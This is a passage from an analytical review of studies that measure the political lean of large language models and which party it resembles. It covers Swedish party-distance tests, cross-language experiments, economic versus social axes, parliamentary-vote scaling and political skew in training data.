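| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
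| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats. But GPT was less than 0.001 closer to them than to the Centre Party, a liberal party with agrarian roots, and Grok was about 0.002 closer to them than to the Moderates, the prime minister's conservative party.

With eight parties, each model has 28 pairs to compare, and some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. No difference remained significant, not even Grok's 0.43-point gap between the Left Party and the Moderates. With only 97 propositions, the test could have missed real differences, but the table can't support the claim that any of the six models has a Social Democratic profile.

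### The nearest party of a model with no opinions

As with the Wahl-O-Mat's score, a model that takes no side still has a nearest party, which makes the distances hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 0 on every proposition. Its distance to a party is then the average strength of the party's own answers, since |0 − p| is 1 for a mild answer and 2 for a firm one:

D = (mild answers + 2 × firm answers) / 97 = 2 − (mild answers / 97)

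A party with 49 mild answers and 48 firm ones would be 1.49 away, one with 30 mild answers would be 1.69 away, and one with only firm answers would be 2.00 away. The nearest party is the one with the most mild answers, regardless of which side the parties took.

The six models are 1.45 to 1.52 from the Social Democrats, about as far as a completely neutral model would be from a party that took mild positions on half the propositions. Neutrality is therefore a serious alternative explanation, especially for GPT, which produced mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. It could also explain Bruinsma's summary in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

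The political part of the distance is easy to separate out. As long as a model's positions are all between −1 and +1,

D = (distance from a neutral model) − (average of b × the sign of p)

The second term is positive when the model tends to take the party's side and negative when it tends to take the opposite side. Calculating it requires each party's distance from a neutral model, which anyone with the parties' answers could work out. GPT can serve as a rough substitute for a neutral model because it was the most neutral of the six. The table below subtracts GPT's distances from the others', so a negative figure means a model is closer to the party than GPT is. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral gave similar answers, so the table shows their average.

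| | Left Party | Greens | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Liberals | Moderates | Christian Democrats | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Grok | +0.14 | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.14 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Compared with GPT, the four models again lean left. Each is closer to all three parties of the left and further from the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. The largest shift is towards the Greens, not the Social Democrats. Grok shifts the other way, most of all towards the nationalist Sweden Democrats. These differences are tiny and GPT is not perfectly neutral, so they aren't enough to identify a party. But they suggest that the Social Democrats come first more because their answers are mild than because the models' texts have a specifically Social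 Democratic slant.

### A neutral prompt that asks for the case in favour

The wording of the prompts is also a problem. A neutral prompt in IssueBench asks for a text about a topic, but the Swedish study's example of one, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", asks for the case in favour. If the Swedish study's other neutral prompts had the same form, a model could write a favourable text just by following instructions.

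The results fit this suspicion. No model produced mostly unfavourable texts on any of the 107 propositions, although some of the propositions conflict. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act and +0.63 on making children eligible for prison. The models are more likely to be arguing for whatever the prompt proposes than expressing a political position, although someone might hold all three views.

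A tendency to agree brings models closer to parties that say yes more often. If it raises every position by c, the distance to a party falls by c × (share of yes answers − share of no answers), provided the positions stay between −1 and +1. With a c of 0.6, the distance to a party that agrees with 58 propositions and rejects 39 falls by 0.6 × 19/97, or about 0.12, while the distance to a party with an even split hardly changes. By comparison, the Social Democrats' lead over the next party was never more than about 0.06.

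A habit of arguing in favour can't explain the whole pattern, however. Grok wrote one-sidedly favourable texts on more propositions than any other model, so the habit should have moved it furthest in the same direction as the rest, but it moved to the right. Testing each proposition in both directions, such as adopting the euro and keeping the krona, would cancel out most of the habit's effect.

The classification is also uncertain. The researchers prepared 540 responses for two people to label by hand, but had not finished this check when they published. IssueBench included such a check, but for a different classifier and for English texts. Errors in separating "mostly pro" from neutral would matter because the gaps between the parties are small.

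### Does the political context explain the contrast with the United States?

In IssueBench, models were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the weaker Swedish result reflects political context, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States on issues such as taxes and welfare. They may be right, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show it.

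The US comparison used 2024 models, 20 issues and two parties, while the Swedish one used 2026 models, 97 issues and eight parties. They also measured parties differently. Röttger and colleagues compared models with the average views of party voters, which can be close to zero when voters are divided. A Swedish party always has a score of at least 1 in one direction or the other, so a neutral text can never be close to any party. If Röttger and colleagues had used an official Democratic yes or no on the death penalty instead of the voters' near-even split, the models' distance from the party on that issue would have changed even with the same models.

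Another test in Sweden gave a much clearer result. When Ricciuti had models choose between the Social Democrats' Magdalena Andersson and the Sweden Democrats' Jimmie Åkesson, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Andersson 99 times out of 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90 times and Mistral Large 82 times. GPT-4o chose her 41 times and otherwise refused. The models were older and chose between only two candidates, but the result shows that running a test in Sweden isn't enough by itself to make models look neutral.

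The distances can't show that American and Chinese models capture the positions of Swedish parties relatively well, which Bruinsma and colleagues also infer. A model could have accurate information about every party's programme and still write balanced texts. Neutral texts could also place a model near the Social Democrats even if it had no information about Sweden.

### Answers that move and parties that differ

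A change in political context can change the nearest party in two ways. A model may give different answers in different countries, such as arguing for a larger welfare state in Swedish than it would in American English. Or it may give the same answers everywhere, while the parties it is compared with hold different positions in each country.

Comparing the same party family in two countries makes the distinction exact. Call the model's answers in the two countries a₁ and a₂, and the positions of the two parties P₁ and P₂. Then

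change in distance = [D(a₁, P₂) − D(a₁, P₁)] + [D(a₂, P₂) − D(a₁, P₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the parties' differences, and the second is the effect of the model's changed answers. Suppose the statement is "The country should admit fewer asylum seekers", and the Democrats' position is −1 while the Danish Social Democrats' is +2. A model answers −1 when the question is about the United States and 0 when it is about Denmark, so its distance from the party grows from 0 to 2. If its answer had stayed at −1, the distance would have grown to 3. The difference between the parties therefore adds 3, and the changed answer subtracts 1.

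If the lean is specifically that of the US Democratic Party, a model's answers should stay the same from country to country. If they matched the Danish Social Democrats on asylum when the test was run in Denmark, the model would have no fixed Democratic profile, and its lean would be centre-left by each country's own standard. Stable answers would be less decisive, since a general centre-left profile could also be the same everywhere.

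### Do models answer differently in other languages?

Researchers have systematically varied the language of the test, which is the closest they have come to varying the country. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) put 239 statements from European voting advice applications to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six models whose answers were least sensitive to rewording. Their overall left-right position in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection, but the differences between languages did not match those between national publics in surveys.

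The agreement between languages could have been a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues trained two models to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This is strong evidence that those models had one set of political opinions rather than one for each language. But the models were mostly small and are now old, and the languages were all western European.

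*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models in 16 languages and found more movement. Each model wrote favourable, unfavourable and neutral passages about 14 topics in every language. For each combination, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the favourable passages from the unfavourable ones, then used it to locate the neutral passages between the two. Differences connected with language explained 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and those connected with the model only 12%.

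However, only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, from differently worded prompts. No language had a consistent lean, since one that moved the models towards one side on democracy might move them the other way on immigration. The pattern matched national differences in cultural values no better than chance. Part of it may also come from the translations, because all the models received the same translated phrases.

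The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Weeber and colleagues recorded whether a model agreed with a policy, while Amayuelas and colleagues measured the slant of a text against the model's own most favourable and unfavourable versions. A text's emphasis can change without the model switching between support and opposition. In both studies, language affected some topics but didn't move models consistently to the left or right, and the shifts did not follow local opinion. This is evidence against the idea that models adopt the politics of whichever country's language they are using.

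Results from the Political Compass test are more mixed. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, sometimes assigning the model a nationality. Language strongly influenced the scores, though less so in smaller models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 14 languages and reports nearly the opposite effect of size. Scores for the smaller version of Cohere's Aya Expanse were scattered around the centre of the chart, while the larger version's scores in almost all languages clustered tightly on the libertarian left. Neither result identifies a party, because a model's score can move a long way within the libertarian left.

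Language is also an imperfect substitute for the user's country. A Spanish prompt could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami, and a Swedish student may well write to a chatbot in English. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests nationality directly, though only on international conflicts. When users stated their nationality, the models' answers moved only slightly towards the user's country on balance, and the shift was statistically significant for just one model. Domestic issues such as taxes or health care could produce different results.

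How evenly a model treats political parties may also vary by country, even if its policy views stay the same. In *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), Mistral's models associated Democrats and Republicans with sharply different sentiment but treated Indian parties evenly. The test measured sentiment toward party names, so it can't show whether the models' answers on Indian policy would also be balanced.

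If the party nearest to a model changes between Western countries, the evidence so far suggests that this is more likely because the parties differ than because the model's answers do. That evidence is indirect, because none of these language studies compared the same answers with parties in two countries.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

To separate the two effects, researchers would need party positions on the same statements in every country. Some voting advice applications for European Parliament elections come close, because they put the same statements to parties across the EU. For the United States, researchers could use many of the Swedish propositions almost unchanged, including those on a wealth tax, nuclear power and the deportation of foreign nationals for minor offences. Others, such as the one on Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, have no national equivalent in the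 US.

Each model would then need four versions of every prompt, covering the United States and Sweden in both English and Swedish. Comparing the answers would show whether the language or the country changed them. The distances from each set of answers to both countries' parties would supply every term in the formula above. Chen already places models and parties on shared CHES scales, which would help where the statements can't be identical.

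Sweden would be a useful country for this experiment because its main centre-left party, the Social Democrats, differs from the US Democrats on some social issues. For example, the Social Democrats reject a third legal gender, while the Greens, the Left Party and the Centre Party support one. If a model consistently favoured a third legal gender under balanced wording, in both languages and for both countries, its position would be close to that of many US Democrats and opposed to that of the Social Democrats.

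## Whether economic and social answers point to the same party

Left-leaning parties can be left on economic issues, social issues or both. Denmark's Social Democrats combine a large welfare state with strict immigration rules, while D66, a Dutch social-liberal party, combines liberal social policies with fairly centrist economics. If a model's economic answers resemble one party's positions and its social answers resemble another's, no single party label describes the model, even if it leans firmly left overall.

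A single left-right score can hide this. Take two invented respondents and an invented social democratic party on scales from 0 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or traditional):

| | Economic | Social | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Respondent B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Social democratic party | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both respondents average 4, so a one-dimensional test would score them as equally moderate left-wingers. They are also equally far from the party, at √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points, but 5.7 points from each other. A's views resemble those of Germany's BSW, and B's resemble those of D66. The average also depends on the mix of questions, so if three quarters of the questions are social, A scores 5 and B scores 3.

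Real models differ in this way too. Aldahoul and colleagues found every model on the Democratic side of their scale, but that scale captures only 32% of the variation in answers to their 46 questions. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models they broke down by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

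### From parliamentary votes to two coordinates

Chen made the most ambitious attempt to place models and parties on both axes at once. Chen had the models vote on 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian ones from 2018 to 2024 and 2,480 Spanish initiatives from 2016 to 2025. Chen showed them only the clauses that propose something, because the preamble to a motion often argues for it. The models could answer "for" or "against", and also "abstain" in Spain, where members of parliament may do so.

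Voting records show what a party supports but don't give it a position on an axis. CHES has expert-scored positions for most of the parties. Chen connects the voting records to these scores in four steps.

1. Each vote becomes a number: +1 for, −1 against and 0 for an abstention. A party is then a row of thousands of numbers.
2. A regression looks for voting patterns that go with the experts' scores. If socially liberal parties vote for a motion and traditional ones vote against it, the motion receives a weight that lowers the social score of anyone who supports it. A motion that all parties support receives no weight. Each motion also has a separate weight for the economic axis.
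3. This produces one equation per axis: position = constant + sum of (weight × vote) over all motions.
4. The model's votes go into the same two equations, which turn them into an economic and a social score.

Chen used partial least squares for the second step because, with 15 Dutch parties and 2,701 motions, countless sets of weights in an ordinary regression would reproduce the experts' scores perfectly. Partial least squares first condenses the motions into a few combined patterns, chosen because they vary with the scores.

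To check the equations, Chen left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from its votes. The predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores, and a second regression method gave the language models very similar positions. Votes are therefore a good guide to a party's position, but they may be a worse guide to a language model's, because a model can vote in ways that no party does.

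### Results in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain

| | Economic axis | Social axis | Highest direct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 4 to 6, level with D66, GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt | About 5 to 6, near DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA | SP, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK |
| Norway | Further left | More liberal | Red, Socialist Left, Greens |
| Spain | Slightly further right than in the other two | Similar to the other two | Left-wing parties |

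In the Netherlands, the models score in the same range on economics as D66, the pro-European party Volt and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. But those parties score 1 to 2 on the social axis, while the models score 5 to 6, close to two Christian parties, CDA and ChristenUnie, and to DENK, which mainly represents voters with a migration background.

In summarizing all three countries, Chen attributes "liberal-progressive socio-cultural values" to the models. That fits the Norwegian scores but not the Dutch ones, which are at the midpoint or slightly to the traditional side of it. Taken at face value, the Dutch scores are roughly those of a Christian democrat. They don't fit a US Democrat or a green, and they fit D66 only on economics.

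Comparing votes directly gives a somewhat different result. Two of the parties the models agreed with most, the Party for the Animals and GroenLinks-PvdA, are among the most socially liberal in parliament. As with Smartvote, the map and the agreement scores are based on the same answers but give different nearest parties.

In Norway, the models were close to the core of the progressive bloc on both axes. The bloc includes Labour, the Greens, the Socialist Left and the far-left Red party, so the result fits left-wing parties in general better than any one of them. The models' direct agreement with Labour, the main centre-left party, was only moderate.

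The Spanish models were nearest to the social democratic PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties, the left-wing ERC and Junts, which Chen describes as centrist. They also fell almost on a straight diagonal line. A regression produces such a line when it has in effect found only one voting pattern. If *t* is how strongly a model's votes follow that pattern, then

economic score = a + b × t and social score = c + d × t

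Every model then falls on the same line, however it votes, so its social score can be calculated from its economic score. This is likely where the economically right-wing parties are also the most traditional, as the conservative PP and the far-right Vox are in Spain. The Spanish map is therefore a poor test of whether the models' economic and social answers diverge.

### Where a random voter lands

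The Dutch scores could also arise without any political views, because the equations give a position to any set of votes, including random ones.

Suppose two parties, at 1 and 9 on the social axis, disagree on ten motions. The liberal party supports six and the traditional party supports the other four. The constant is 5, and each vote moves the score by 0.4, down if it matches the liberal party's vote and up if it matches the traditional party's. The liberal party's score is then 5 − 10 × 0.4 = 1, which matches its position on the axis.

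| Way of voting | Social score |
|---|---|
| With the liberal party every time | 1 |
| With the liberal party on 60% of motions | 4.2 |
| In favour of every motion | 5 − 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.2 |
| At random | 5 on average |

A voter who supports every motion appears slightly liberal because more of the motions are liberal than conservative. That voter gets the same score as one with a weak but real liberal preference.

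Adding motions makes the random voter's position more precise. With ten motions, random votes scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With 2,701 equally weighted motions, it falls to 4/√2,701, or 0.08. Several models voting at random would therefore form a tight cluster that looked like a shared ideology. In a real parliament, the weights are uneven and the random voter's exact position depends on which motions most parties support, but it would usually fall in the middle of the party system.

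For the Netherlands, Chen's equations put the models near the middle of both axes, at 4 to 6 on one and 5 to 6 on the other. Some models may have had weak or inconsistent preferences that pulled both scores towards the middle. The apparent gap between their economic and social views would then come from the parties' positions. D66, Volt and GroenLinks-PvdA are much closer to the middle on Chen's economic axis than on the social one, so a voter in the middle of both is close to them only on economics.

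Random voting can't explain why the models agreed far more with left-wing parties than with the far right, because a random voter agrees with every party about half the time. A habit of voting "for" could contribute to the gap, since it raises agreement with parties that support many motions. Opposition parties often do, because many motions criticise the government or tell it what to do. The parties with the highest agreement in the Netherlands and Norway all spent the whole period in opposition. But so did the Dutch far-right party Forum for Democracy, which had some of the lowest agreement, so a habit of voting "for" can explain at most part of the gap.

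Chen's experiment with party names is further evidence that the smaller models' votes were not purely political. It attributed each motion to different parties in turn without changing the text. In all three countries, Llama 2 became more supportive when the prompt named a party, and in Spain it did so for parties of every ideology. Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party. GPT-4o mini reacted along more political lines and was less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties.

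Most of the models were small, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Six were general-purpose open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two were specialised Norwegian and Spanish models, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Mistral 7B gave unusable answers to 15% of the Dutch motions. The smallest models also changed their votes most often when Chen reworded the prompt, although the overall pattern of agreement remained. The two GPT models rarely changed theirs, so their results are unlikely to come from random voting. The results could still reflect a habit of voting "for", which would also persist after rewording.

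Chen's comparison doesn't include a random voter or a voter who is always in favour. Putting both through the same equations would show how much of each position comes from politics. Debevc and colleagues balanced the social statements in their Political Compass test beforehand, so that a model that gives the same answer every time scores no better than chance.

### An earlier study with an always-agree baseline

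In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested the two extremes of this habit. They gave six models English translations of 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, and added two imaginary respondents, one that always agreed and one that always disagreed. The respondent that always agreed matched left-wing and centrist parties better than right-wing ones, because the left-wing and centrist parties had agreed with more of the statements.

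To remove this effect, Ceron and colleagues analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately. Right-wing parties reject more statements, so the rejections of a model with no political lean should match them most often. But the models' rejections matched left-wing parties more often. For the largest Llama 2 model, the match was about four times as high with the left as with the right. This is better evidence of a real left lean than overall agreement scores are.

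They also used only statements on which a model's position was stable. The model had to give the same answer when they reworded the statement or swapped the order of the answer options, and the opposite answer when they negated the statement. This filter removes random answers and automatic agreement, but it left few answers from the smallest models.

The larger models' answers supported environmental protection, an expanded welfare state and a liberal society. But they also tended to support law-and-order policies, which right-wing parties usually favour, and showed no consistent position on migration. The economic answers were also mixed, with moderate support for free-market policy and restraint in public spending. Welfare expansion and spending restraint are hard to combine in one party programme, so calling the models left-wing on economics is only partly accurate.

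A party with this profile would be green on climate, social democratic on welfare and conservative on crime. The law-and-order result is less reliable than the others, because the three annotators who sorted the statements into policy areas agreed least about which ones belonged under law and order. The 2024 profile also doesn't seem to describe later models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a very weak stance on law and order and opposition to restrictive migration policy.

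### Which arguments models keep and which they expand

A newer study, *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), measures the lean without asking for votes or opinions. The researchers asked eight models neutral questions on 28 topics, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" Each model answered every question five times at six lengths. The researchers compared the answers with a list of 243 arguments for and against. For 26 topics, they also assigned the two sides to opposite ends of the social axis, the economic axis or both.

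They measured emphasis in several ways, and two of the measures lead to opposite conclusions about which lean is stronger. The first is priority, or which arguments a model keeps when space is short. An argument scores 3 if it appears in most answers at every length from 50 to 200 words, 2 if it does so at only some of those lengths, 1 if it appears only occasionally and 0 if it never appears. The second is elaboration, the share of an answer's words given to each argument, measured in answers with a limit of at least 150 words or no limit.

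| Average over eight models | Social lean (positive = libertarian) | Economic lean (positive = left) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every argument | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Priority | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Elaboration | +0.23 | +0.31 |

The list contains slightly more libertarian and left-wing arguments than opposing ones, so the first row is not zero. All eight models exceeded that row on both axes and both measures. But the social lean was stronger in what they kept, and the economic lean was stronger in what they expanded. So neither axis is clearly dominant, even within one study of the same models.

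Models also tended to put the same sides' arguments first, opening with a libertarian argument in 62.5% of answers on social topics and a left-wing one in 57.3% of answers on economic topics. They dismissed the opening argument 9.6% of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0% of the time when it was libertarian.

These scores are hard to translate into party positions because of how the study assigns topics to the axes. It counts support for abolishing the right to bear arms as authoritarian, since abolition restricts individuals, so a model that stressed arguments for gun control, as most Democrats do, would look less liberal. It counts opposition to affirmative action as right-wing on economics, whereas Struthers and colleagues treated minority quotas as a social question. Only nine topics bear on the economic axis, including subsidies for space exploration and a ban on private military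 companies. None covers tax rates or health insurance, which would better separate Democrats from European social democrats.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say that their scores are not absolute measures of political bias. The scores of +0.30 on one axis and +0.18 on the other also can't be compared as distances on a common scale. The results are good evidence of which way the models lean on each axis, but they don't show whether a model's economics are those of a Democrat or a social democrat.

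### Essays and the limits of what models will argue

On the Political Compass, some models lean equally far on both axes. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each of the test's 62 statements. GPT-3.5 then rated each essay from strong agreement to strong disagreement. In a check of 248 essays, its ratings matched the researchers' about 90% of the time when the comparison counted only agreement and disagreement.

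| Model | Economic (negative = left) | Social (negative = liberal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −6.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.0 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.7 | −3.1 |

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi classed 14 of the models as both left and liberal. In seven of those, the economic and social scores differed by no more than 0.6 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were centrist on economics and moderately liberal on social issues, which would suit the Dutch party D66, or perhaps the Democrats by European standards. GPT-5 mini was far to the left on both axes, more like a green party, so even models from one company don't all share a profile.

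However, it is doubtful that GPT-4o is centrist on economics. On the Wahl-O-Mat it was nearest to the socialist Die Linke and far from the free-market FDP. Among Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's eight models, it gave the most extra space to left-wing economic arguments. An essay that covers both sides of a question may be rated neutral, which moves the score towards the centre. GPT-4o's −0.4 may therefore reflect balanced essays about economics rather than support for centrist policies.

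In the same table, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical scores, +0.4 on economics and +2.4 on the social axis, which would make both slightly authoritarian. Shared opinions are unlikely to produce such an exact match. More likely, most of their essays were neutral or missing, and the test's scoring formula gives that position to a respondent who takes no side. If so, these scores also come from the formula and not from political answers.

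Azzopardi and Moshfeghi were mainly interested in the range of views that each model would express, which they call its Overton window, after the political-science term for the range of acceptable opinion. They gave every model eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian of the economic left, and measured how much of the chart its answers covered, which ranged from less than 1% to 67%. Most models did not produce essays that fit authoritarian roles or roles that combined right-wing economics with liberal social views, which is roughly the FDP's position.

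*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' economic and social positions tended to go together, although the newer models it tested shifted much further when asked to. It gave a 70-item questionnaire to seven commercial models in May 2026. When given no role, all seven were on the progressive side of the social axis, and six were also left of centre on economics. The exception, Grok 4.3, was slightly to the right, at 45.8 on a scale where 100 is furthest left. The models varied widely in how often they took a side. Qwen3.6 Max chose the neutral option for 82% of its answers, so its position depends mainly on the other 18%.

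Bućan and colleagues then asked for specific combinations of economic and social positions. All seven models came closer to the requested position when it was left-wing and progressive or right-wing and traditional than when it was left-wing and traditional or right-wing and progressive. The average difference ranged from 5.8 to 12.9 points, depending on the model. In another test, the roles covered economics and the power of government but not social tradition. The authoritarian right-wing role still moved every model to the traditional side of the social axis.

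This pattern resembles the way Americans bundle economic and social views, and parties elsewhere bundle them too. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.48 between left-right and GAL-TAN scores in party programmes collected by the Manifesto Project. That is not far below the 0.54 that Ibrahim and colleagues found between the economic and social views of US citizens. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the project's left-right score includes some social topics, which raises its correlation with GAL-TAN. Even so, a model could also have learned from European party programmes to connect the two axes. Bućan and colleagues add that the questionnaire itself may link them, because some of its items affect more than one axis.

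### Which party each combination would fit

| Economic answers | Social answers | Party they would fit | Closest match in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately left | Clearly liberal | US Democrats | Priority scores in the argument study, but only in relative strength |
| Clearly left | Liberal overall, less so on migration in some countries | European social democrats | Norwegian votes, which also fit parties further left |
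| Clearly left | Very liberal | European greens | Essays by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Centrist or right | Clearly liberal | Liberal parties such as D66 or the FDP | Essays by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Centrist | Mildly traditional | Christian democrats | Dutch votes, which may partly reflect random or automatic answers |

Models most often land on the left on both the economic and the social axis. This was the result in the Norwegian votes, for all eight models in the argument study, for six of the seven in the 2026 questionnaire, and for just over half of those that wrote essays. Most models are therefore unlikely to have a free-market liberal profile, and they also fit poorly with D66's centrist economics and the BSW's restrictive social policies. The evidence that current models really split between the axes is weak, because the clearest examples come from old models or from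 scoring that counts neutral answers as positions.

But Democrats, social democrats and greens are all on the left of both axes, so left-leaning answers on both don't show which of them a model is closest to. That would require measuring how far left the economic answers are on a scale that includes all three, and none of the studies above does this. The Political Compass comes closest, since GPT-5 mini's economic score of −6.2 is very far from where the website places the Democrats. However, the website places the Democrats further right than the expert surveys do.

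The models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with American voters only partly fit a Democratic profile. They were mostly further left than strong Democrats on health care, welfare and government spending, but less liberal on immigration and guns. This combination is closer to the views of a European social democrat than to those of a green or a Democrat.

This conclusion is tentative because most models were to the right of strong Democrats on taxes. The survey also had no questions written for European parties, so it can show where the models differ from Democrats but not whether they would agree with the SPD or Labour.

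## Whether the lean comes from American material or from general training aims

People who discuss the lean often confuse the claim that it has an American source with the claim that its content is that of an American party. Either can be true without the other. If an American company trains its model to avoid harm and discrimination, the source is American, but the model's answers might suit a German Social Democrat as well as a US Democrat. If a French company trains a model on French and British newspapers, and the model's answers happen to favour subsidised private health insurance and race-conscious university admissions, the lean is Democratic in content but has no American source.

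The source of the lean is some evidence of which party it resembles, but it can't settle the question. A model that learned mostly from American political writing had more chances to pick up positions that only Democrats hold.

The lean could have several sources. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it English. They then fine-tune it on sample conversations, some of which other language models wrote. Finally, they train it to give answers that human raters prefer, or that meet general aims such as honesty and fairness. American influence could enter at any of these stages, but English text also comes from Britain, India and Nigeria, and from Europeans writing in a second language.

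### Political content in the training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* looks for the lean in the training data. It covers Pythia, Falcon2 and OLMo 3, three families of models whose training data is public and barely overlaps. The researchers took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six collections. Two language models labelled every document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

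| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 conversations | Fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preferences | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

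Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six collections. The data for later training contains less political material but is more one-sided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news stories. Falcon2's developer is in Abu Dhabi, so the skew isn't limited to collections that American developers assembled.

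"Left-leaning" has an American meaning in these figures. The labelling instructions defined the left label as a bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints". They gave "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as examples of left-wing language, and "death tax" and "pro-life" as examples of right-wing language. The news stories in the test came from popular US websites. A British Labour politician's article about the National Health Service would probably have counted as left-leaning too, and nobody sorted the documents by country, so the ratios don't show how much of the left-leaning text is American.

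The documents' topics suggest that some of the material is American. Left-leaning documents often discussed racial minorities, affordable housing and farming in California, while right-leaning ones discussed gun laws and net neutrality, a dispute about US internet regulation. But Indian politics was also a common topic in several collections.

To check the labels, the researchers also matched web addresses to 94 US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents, depending on the collection. This supports the labels less than it appears to, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so equal numbers of documents from every outlet would have produced a left-leaning share of 79%.

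A second analysis is less tied to American parties. It scores each collection on eight policy issues:

score = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of +0.59. The scores were +0.36 for an expanded welfare state and −0.49 for free-market economic policy. RefinedWeb was much closer to balanced on restricting migration (−0.09) and on law and order (−0.13).

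Aldahoul and colleagues found roughly this profile when they compared models with American voters. The models were further left on climate and welfare than on immigration. The resemblance is suggestive, but the score can't distinguish a Democrat's economics from a social democrat's because it only counts documents on each side. A thousand mild defences of unemployment insurance would count as much as a thousand calls to nationalise the banks.

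### How closely do models follow their data?

The researchers then gave the models the 239 statements that Ceron and colleagues had used and scored the models' answers on the same eight issues. On average, a model's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of its training data.

This correlation shows that the data and the models lean the same way, but not that the models learned their priorities from the data. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any left-leaning document collection or model will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. By the published document counts, a model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly above Falcon2's actual 0.88. As the researchers say, the correlation also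 doesn't show that changing the data would change the models.

OLMo 3 is the only one of the three families with public data and intermediate versions for each stage of training, so it best shows when the lean appears. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on all eight issues, though its stances were weaker and two were not statistically significant. Stances in the fine-tuning conversations were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining text on five issues, including welfare and migration, as was true of the preference data on three. The correlation between model and data rose only from 0.91 late in pretraining to 0.96 after fine-tuning.

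This suggests that pretraining sets the direction of the lean and later training reinforces it. One family of models isn't enough to show that this holds generally, and an earlier comparison seems to contradict it.

### Base models near zero

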